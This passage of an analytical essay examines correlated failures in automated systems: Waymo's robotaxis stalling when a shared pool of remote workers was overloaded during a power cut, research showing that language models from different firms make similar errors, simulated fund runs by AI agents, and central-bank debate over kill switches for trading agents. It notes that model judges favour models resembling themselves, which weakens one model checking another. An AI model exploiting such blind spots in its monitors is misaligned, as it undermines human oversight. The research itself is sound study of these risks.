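Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, so they stop and then take their turn. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described this procedure in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

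The workers advise the cars but do not drive them. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that workers answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolve most requests before anyone replies. But at dark traffic signals during the December power cut, some cars stood still until a worker answered.

Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut. They had worked in smaller outages but, like Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, were no longer suitable once numbers had grown.

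### From noon to 8:24 p.m.

The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the emergency, fire and police departments. The timeline below combines the two filings with text messages from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which Mass Transit reported in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

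- 12:00: The first signals went dark. By Waymo's account, its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours.
- 2:20: The first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
- About 3:00: Waymo started calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers began phoning Waymo's hotline for emergency services.
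- About 5:00: Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed.
- 5:14: An ambulance set out and met a stopped Waymo car on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- 5:43: A dispatcher called the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later.
- 5:46: Lurie texted Mawakana about the same fire.
- About 5:55: Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.
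- 6:00 to 8:00: Reports of incidents to the city reached their peak.
- 8:24: Mawakana wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. Traffic was getting worse and it was getting dark.

Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Ending rides did not help cars already waiting for an answer to their requests, and cars returning to a depot could meet more dark traffic signals and send more requests until they were parked. Some people may also have reported cars that had been stopped for a while.

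### What the 1,593 stops include

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppage events, or almost two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stops with cars.

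Waymo cautions that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a crowded merge, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without expert review of each stop. These points are reasonable, but Waymo could settle much of the matter by publishing the number of such stops on an ordinary Saturday. It could also publish how long the stops in the total lasted, since a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop currently count the same.

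The city's records contain 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city believes its staff were too busy to record many incidents, and it admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such cases.

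The hotline, a second shared fallback, was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

### How a shared pool of workers runs out

Such a pool can fall behind quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 70 workers and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The workers can answer 140 requests a minute, so they keep up as long as each car sends less than one request every 800/140 ≈ 5.7 minutes. A car then rarely waits much longer than the 30 seconds its request takes.

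Now suppose that each car needs another answer after every 2 minutes of driving. The workers still answer 140 requests a minute, so 140 cars set off each minute and 140 × 2 = 280 are moving at any time. The other 520 are waiting, 70 of them while a worker deals with their request and 450 in the queue. Each wait lasts 520/140 ≈ 3.7 minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

| Driving time between requests | Cars waiting at any time | Average wait |
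|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 240 | 1.7 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 520 | 3.7 minutes |
| 1 minute | 660 | 4.7 minutes |

The company would need 160 workers to eliminate the queue if each car sent a request every 2 minutes. It could also keep its 70 workers and let the cars drive for 6 minutes between requests, which would leave about 60 cars waiting for 30 seconds each.

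A waiting car sends no new requests, which helps limit the queue, but waiting cars also get in the way of others. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. If the confusion makes each request take 45 seconds, the workers in the example can answer only 93 a minute, and the number of waiting cars rises from 520 to about 613. Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral. Waymo has since told the city that it created a way to prioritize operational problems, which gives this idea some support.

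### How many workers Waymo had

The figure of 70 comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which states that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That count is from 17 February 2026, two months after the power cut. These workers serve every city where Waymo operates, and each is allowed to handle only the types of request they have qualified for. So the number who could help at San Francisco's dark signals in December may have been well below 70.

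At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, or to say when the company would have more capacity. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to also refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The number of requests in the example is almost certainly too high. Waymo counted a little over 7,000 crossings of dark signals that day. If every one had needed a 30-second confirmation, 70 workers could have handled them all in about 50 minutes. A backlog would have built up only if the requests came in a short burst, took much longer than 30 seconds each, included many that had other causes, or went to far fewer than 70 people. Waymo has not published enough to show which of these happened.

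A dark signal was within each car's operating range, but the rate of requests for help exceeded what the pool of remote workers was staffed to handle. Waymo plans its staffing from past request rates by city and time of day, so the pool was prepared for ordinary days and small outages. A test of one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong, because a worker would have answered within seconds. Outsiders cannot quantify the overload, as they can for Britain's reserve in 2019, because Waymo has disclosed neither the request rate it planned for nor the peak.

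The system was much more loosely coupled than a power grid. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and a manager could have acted sooner. But there were not enough of the people who normally sort out stopped cars to handle the requests.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two technical fixes. Staff now receive an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request remote assistance less often. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead signals. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that the company promised to keep a communication line open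 to officials during large events.

Marking the region is the better fix because it removes the requests, whereas an alert only tells managers about them earlier. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had been free to go without confirmation. But marking the region removes the second check from every car there at once, so if the software misjudges some kind of dark intersection, all the cars may make the same mistake. It is hard to say how much protection the check gave, since remote workers can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

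Neither fix helps much with a surge that has another cause, such as an earthquake. Zoox, a rival company, has a more general safeguard. It wrote in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example with a request every 2 minutes, 70 workers could support about 350 cars without a queue. Limiting the number of cars only helps if the company withdraws them before they get stuck and gets them off the road. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies test them with local agencies.

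### Other stoppages in 2026

San Francisco does not appear to have had another power cut that would test the fixes on the same scale. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock on 4 July 2026 and that some ran out of battery. Other reports put the number in the dozens. A system for marking blackouts would not have helped in that traffic jam. Lurie then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

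The largest comparable event elsewhere was in Wuhan, China, where at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. One passenger, stuck on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides, told City News Service that calls from the car's help screen kept cutting off (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

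Police blamed a "system failure" for the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). So many cars stopping at once suggests a common-mode failure in something they all relied on, and no outside shock like San Francisco's power cut is known. But without a detailed public explanation, this is only a guess. China responded by suspending new robotaxi licenses and barring companies from enlarging their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

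In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in six American cities after some of its cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It also recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update. When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, cars stopped at the water instead and blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The update may have made the cars more cautious, though Waymo has not confirmed a connection. Stopping is much safer for passengers than driving into deep water, but it obstructs everyone else on the street.

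Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. that day, after cars had already got stuck. Five days later, it paused service across the Bay Area ahead of more forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Cars kept off the road need no fallback, but Waymo can't pause service ahead of a substation fire because such fires aren't forecast.

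## Experiments with groups of AI agents under stress

Waymo's cars all run one company's software, so they unsurprisingly responded to dark traffic signals in the same way. It is less clear whether AI agents from rival companies would fail together. In a market, they would have to make mistakes at the same time and in the same direction, because one agent's mistaken sale partly cancels out another's mistaken purchase. Researchers have compared the errors of large language models, which power chatbots and many newer AI agents, and have put groups of agents into simulated markets.

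### Similar errors across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
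|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm questions, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas a shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. Firms that each buy the best model on the market may therefore get similar errors from different suppliers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, a shared developer and a shared underlying design matter more than accuracy.

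Overall agreement would be a poor measure of similarity, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for it with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

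The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and each question has ten options. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both give the same wrong answer on about 0.4%, so they agree on 64.4%. If they actually agree on 82%, the score is (0.82 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.5. (The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

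Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Preliminary checks suggested that question difficulty explained little of this similarity, and that a different internal design may not be enough to make models more diverse.

A later test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting the best one, but the vote would have been much more accurate if the models had erred independently. If 15 models were each right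 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people, so random guessing is a weak baseline. Answer keys can also be wrong, in which case every good model will make the same "error". This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. A wrong key is most plausible for questions that every model misses, such as the 160 that all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got wrong. On those questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, as expected from random guessing, to 100%.

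Kim and colleagues' main statistic also does not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. Their hiring simulation comes closer to measuring simultaneous failure. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are failures, since every firm should turn down an unsuitable applicant. But when one model misjudges an applicant, the other firms' models cannot be relied on to correct the error.

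Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of answers from another company's model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and the other company's model 51%.

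### Different behavior outside the training range

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded images. Models that read photographs of the retina showed the same pattern on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers call this underspecification because many different rules fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one a model learns.

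Suppose several trading agents learn from past data in which prices fell sharply on every day of heavy trading and on no other day. One agent may learn to sell when prices fall sharply, and another to sell when trading is heavy. They behave identically in every test on that data. If prices then fall sharply while trading is thin, the first agent sells and the second holds.

Underspecification therefore predicts that some separately trained agents will fail outside their operating range and others won't, and that no test inside the range will reveal which. The work on similar errors predicts that most will fail in the same way. The two predictions imply different values of *b*, the failure rate in the rare state of the shared-cause model.

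The two sets of results are compatible because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared models on ordinary exam questions, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared them on inputs unlike their training data. To test the two predictions against each other, a study would have to put models from several companies in conditions their developers had not prepared them for and record what each one did. The Colombian exam comes a little closer to such a test, since Colombian law is probably a small part of the models' training text, and the models made very similar errors on it. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rose slightly on harder questions, so there was no sign that errors became more varied near the limits of the models' knowledge. But answering a hard exam question is different from selling shares in an unfamiliar situation. On present evidence, language models from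 different companies seem more likely than not to fail in similar ways, but the evidence is too limited to estimate *b*.

Underspecification gives less protection to firms whose agents all run on one model, because those agents are copies rather than separately trained models. But even copies can behave differently, as they did in a simulation of a run on a fund.

### A run on a simulated fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues let AI agents decide whether to withdraw their money from a simulated investment fund. The European Central Bank published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own.

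Fifty investors each hold one share. Thirty of them choose between redeeming it now and staying until the end, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that 1, because its assets are hard to sell quickly, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the economy. When θ is 0.6, the payoffs are:

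| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor earns more by staying if fewer than 20 others redeem, and by redeeming if more than 20 do. As in a bank, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both stable outcomes. Redeeming always pays more when θ is below 0.5, and staying always pays more when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, the best choice depends on how many others redeem.

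In one set of runs, the agents used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning that resembles methods used in algorithmic trading. Each agent keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying are worth at each level of θ. After every round it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

The agent normally takes the option with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random, less and less often over 500,000 rounds. It never receives the formula for the payoffs.

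In the other runs, every agent was a copy of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy received a description of the game, including the formula, and made one decision without practice.

Both types of agent redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.76. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched at about 0.56. The language-model agents split between redeeming and staying, although they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the randomness of their output to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs apparently led them to reason differently. In their written reasoning at θ = 0.55, some assumed that the other investors would settle on the better outcome, some that they would play safe, and some that they were equally likely to do either.

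The researchers then added a risk of default by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model agents behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents all redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85, even where staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row would cut an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, which is less than the payoff from redeeming. The chance of that in any five rounds is 1 in 3,125, but each agent plays roughly 20,000 rounds at each level of θ. A default lowers the estimates of everyone who stayed at the same time. The agents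 then redeem and rarely try staying again, so their low estimates go uncorrected. Each redemption also makes staying less attractive, which encourages more redemptions. Once all the others redeem, staying at θ = 0.8 is worth only about 1.05 on average, so a single default can put an agent off staying.

At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay and later gradually switched to redeeming. Agents that gave less weight to each new payoff switched later, and those that gave the least weight were still staying when the experiment ended.

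The agents were much less prone to run when defaults were milder, even though the average payoff was held constant. When investors who stayed got 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, the agents switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower.

In a version without default risk, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. When the readings were less accurate, the Q-learning agents redeemed more than theory predicts, but some stayed while others redeemed. The language-model agents all reasoned that everyone would redeem below some threshold, and they behaved much as the theory predicts. Small differences in information can prevent a group of similar learners from all acting at once.

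### What the fund game leaves out

The researchers trained and tested the Q-learning agents on the same range of θ, and the training included defaults, so the agents' run was not a response to an out-of-distribution shock. It shows that a group of agents can produce a run without such a shock, because each agent's choice worsens the payoffs from which the others learn. The result does not show how the same agents would respond to a θ or a cost of selling that they had not encountered before.

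The game also has no market price, so one fund's sales cannot hurt another, whereas in August 2007 they did. All 30 active agents in a run are the same type, but a real market would mix types. Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. Q-learning with a table of estimates is far simpler than the systems large trading firms can build, and R1 is an old model by late 2026.

The language-model agents may not do as well in a less familiar problem. When they received private readings of θ, they sometimes identified the game in their reasoning as a standard one from economic theory. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the basic game shows that the agents were not just recalling a known solution. This argument is fair for the basic game but weaker for the version with private readings, in which all the agents reached the textbook answer. The researchers tried other wordings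 of the instructions, but only in the basic game. When they removed every reference to finance, fewer agents redeemed. If many firms gave their agents similar instructions, the wording could become a shared setting, like the thresholds in protection relays.

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model decides whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and quantity because such models are weak at numerical reasoning. The simulation reproduced a pattern from real markets, where returns tend to be lower after a price has come close to its record high. This suggests the agents share some human biases, which could make them err together. But reproducing a pattern from ordinary markets is weak evidence of how the agents would trade in a crash. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination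 failures in simplified financial settings, cautions that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

A more informative experiment would prepare agents from several companies on calm markets, then remove most of the buyers without warning. It would measure how many agents sold, how quickly they sold, and how much each sale moved the price for the other agents. This would test the value of *b* and the strength of the feedback.

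### Central banks' assessments

The Bank of England has begun experiments of this general kind. Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, they could worsen price swings in a crisis. The Bank is working on simulation methods with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. They want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same things together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Logos, a joint project with the BIS in which AI agents manage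 portfolios in simulated markets.

In January, a committee of MPs said that the Bank of England's "wait-and-see approach" to AI exposed the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected that description in a letter published in April and pointed to the planned tests of herding. By June, Breeden was saying that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes this as a possible shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

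Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, had raised the subject in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 11 November 2026 he gave a speech that the Bank of England (2026) lists as *Principals and Agents*. In it he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

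Later that month, the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited. Business Quarter gives figures from a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
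| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), these percentages describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector. So 2% means about two firms. That supports the committee's view, but the number of firms does not measure how much money their agents control, and a few large holders of the same positions could start a cascade.

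Older kinds of AI are already common in trading. The same researchers' summary of the fund experiment, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. It is hard to know how many of those programs learn and how many mostly follow fixed rules. The committee's reassurance covers autonomous agents, a much narrower group.

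Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar worries in November 2026. He warned of herding by AI models, manipulation by self-learning algorithms, and agents that speed up bank runs by rapidly withdrawing customers' deposits. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk. The survey concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing profits from AI, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about herding.

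These are all judgments about what could happen. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that evidence from deployed systems is limited, so officials must rely on simulations and comparisons with older automated systems.

### Whether AI agents could steady markets

AI agents could also make markets calmer. In the fund experiment, the language-model agents never redeemed when the fund was strong, and the possibility of default did not set off a run. Even their disagreement helped in one respect. At θ = 0.6, if 15 of the 30 active investors redeem, those who stay still get about 1.07, more than those who redeemed, so they have no reason to follow. Anand and colleagues count the disagreement as a weakness because it makes the outcome hard to predict, but a partial withdrawal is much better for the fund than having all 30 leave.

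In a real market, agents that estimate what an asset is worth might buy when forced sales push its price too low, as new investors may have done at the end of the losses of August 2007. They would need spare capital, and their owners would have to leave them running. An AI agent's better judgment won't help if an automatic stop halts its trading, as happened to many trading programs in the Flash Crash. Such agents could plausibly steady a market through modest shocks, but this hasn't yet been tested in a setting where the agents lose money and their owners can switch them off.

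### Proposed kill switches

Breeden suggested considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September 2026, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Anand and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, and want safeguards that work whatever type of AI investors use.

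A switch that stopped all trading would resemble the American rule that halts the stock market after a 7% fall. Like that rule, it would work poorly when a fall was justified, but officials would not have to determine within seconds whether AI had caused the fall.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would be riskier. If those agents had become important buyers, turning them off would remove much of the demand and leave some of them with half-finished hedges. It would also make every agent respond in the same way at once, as the German solar switches would have done. Officials could reduce that danger by limiting the size of new orders before stopping them altogether, or by switching off only the model at fault, if they could identify it in time.

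Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals, such as keeping markets stable. This might prevent some harmful selling, but a firm that adopted such goals alone would have to accept losses that its rivals avoided, so the same rule would probably have to apply to every firm. Human approval is a less promising safeguard because Breeden considers it unrealistic to involve a person in every action.

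Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how the firms trained them. If a regulator knew that ten large funds relied on the same model, it could test that model in a simulated crash and ask the funds to change their settings or limit their positions, well before anyone needed a kill switch.

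## Whether such failures give early warning

Kill switches and circuit breakers act only after a failure has started. Researchers have also looked for signs that would let people act sooner, mostly in fluctuations in prices, voltages or populations. A sound theory predicts such signs in systems that lose stability gradually. But many automated systems fail in a different way, and warning signals have performed poorly in markets and power grids.

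### How a system slows down

Suppose *x* is a system's distance from its point of balance. In each short interval d*t*, the system recovers a fraction *k* d*t* of that distance, while random disturbances add *s*² d*t* to the variance of *x*. So *k* is the speed of recovery and *s* is the size of the noise.

Without new disturbances, a fraction e<sup>−*k*</sup> of any deviation would remain after one unit of time. New disturbances are unrelated to earlier ones, so e<sup>−*k*</sup> is also the correlation between readings one time unit apart.

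The variance *V* settles where recovery and noise cancel out. Recovery multiplies each deviation by 1 − *k* d*t*, which lowers *V* by about 2*kV* d*t*, and noise raises it by *s*² d*t*. Setting the two equal gives

*V* = *s*²/(2*k*).

With *s* at 1, the results are:

| Recovery rate *k* | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
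| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |

This is called critical slowing down. An observer who cannot measure *k* directly can still watch for a rise in both the variance and the correlation. The feedback *g* in the formula *s*/(1 − *g*) corresponds to e<sup>−*k*</sup>, so *k* is close to 0 when *g* is close to 1.

Variance and correlation together are more informative than variance alone. If *k* stays at 1 and the noise grows from 1 to about 3.2, the variance also rises to 5, but the correlation stays at 0.37 because the system is as stable as before.

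In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argue for using these signs across many fields. In their simulation of a harvested population, a heavier harvest raised the correlation between successive readings from 0.76 to 0.90 and made the typical fluctuation almost six times as large. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed the slowing itself. The review also cites a study that found rising correlation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate.

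### Gradual loss of stability and sudden shocks

The theory applies only when the recovery rate falls toward zero slowly enough for an observer to collect many readings on the way. Scheffer and colleagues name two situations in which there is nothing to detect. In the first, a rare extreme event pushes a system out of a stable state without any earlier change in its stability. In the second, outside conditions change quickly and permanently. A short circuit near Virginia's data centers is a shock of the first kind.

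Automated thresholds make the problem worse. A protection relay has no effect on the voltage until the voltage reaches the relay's limit. If a thousand relays are set to disconnect power plants at 435 kV, a grid at 415 kV recovers from small fluctuations exactly as it would without the relays, so analyzing those fluctuations can't reveal them. Stop-loss orders and forced liquidations are hidden in the same way. Scheffer and colleagues suggest measuring recovery directly by giving a system a small, safe push, but a push that stays below the thresholds wouldn't reveal them either.

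Slowing down could still appear if the thresholds were widely spread and some agents were already responding, or if traders adjusted their positions continuously as prices moved, because the feedback would then grow gradually.

Even when a system approaches collapse gradually, the variable being measured may show no warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that in fairly simple ecological models the usual warning signals can be absent before a collapse, depending on the direction in which the system is losing stability. An observer would need to know the mathematics of the coming collapse to choose what to measure, and they note that people often learn this only afterwards.

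Early warning signals can also be false positives. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show these signals even though they have no critical transition.

### Stock market crashes

Two studies looked for slowing down before well-known financial crashes, and neither found much evidence of it. Both removed slow trends from the data, calculated the signals in a moving window, and used Kendall's τ to measure whether the signals rose. This statistic compares the values at every pair of dates, and is 1 if the later value is always higher, −1 if it is always lower, and about 0 if there is no trend.

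In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) studied three American and two European share indices. Correlation rose little or not at all before the crashes they examined, but variance rose strongly. They concluded that crashes come from growing disturbances, not from weakening recovery, meaning that *s* rises while *k* stays steady. They also ran 5,000 simulations of a market in which traders copy each other, and found no consistent signal before its crashes.

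A search of 115 years of the Dow Jones index, done to see how often variance gives a false alarm, found 16 very strong upward trends in variance (τ above 0.9). Five came before the four major crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, four came before lesser crises, and seven were not followed by a crisis.

The count of nine correct warnings out of 16 depends on generous scoring. A signal that began three years before the 1929 crash counted as a warning of it, as did one that began more than four years before the 2000 crash. Another success matched a signal in the American index to a crisis in Israel in 1983. By the listed dates, the signals were on for about 22 of the 115 years, so an investor who left the market each time would have been out of it for almost a fifth of the time.

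In September 2015 variance was rising in the Nasdaq index and the main German index, and Guttal and colleagues wrote that a further rise over the next few months could indicate an impending crisis. No crash on the scale of 2008 followed.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, tested four crises using six data series, two sample lengths and three indicators. Simple significance tests rated almost every trend in the indicators as highly significant, including many in the wrong direction. But each moving window shares most of its data with the one before it, so an indicator tends to drift up or down for long stretches even when the data are random. They therefore estimated how often trends as strong as those they observed would arise by chance, which changed the results substantially.

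After this correction, correlation rose significantly at the 5% level only in the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987 (*p* = 0.045). It rose in the 200 trading days before the market's peak but fell in the 500-day sample. An indicator for a measure of credit risk before the 2008 crisis was also significant at first, but Diks and colleagues traced this to a change in the shape of the data. Chance alone should make about two of the 36 tests significant, which is close to what they found. They did not clearly confirm the rise in variance either, though they used shorter windows than Guttal and colleagues.

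Diks and colleagues give several reasons why markets may not fit the theory. One is that share prices behave much like a random walk, in which each price is the last price plus a random step. The correlation between successive prices is then close to 1 even in calm times, so it has little room to rise. Another reason is that traders react to warnings, and if enough of them believed an alarm and sold, they could cause the predicted crash.

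*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* maps how movements in one European stock index pass to others, and reports that the pattern switches rapidly back and forth before market shifts. The finding began with a visual inspection of the data, so it needs to be tested on crises that were not in that data.

### Seven cryptocurrency cascades

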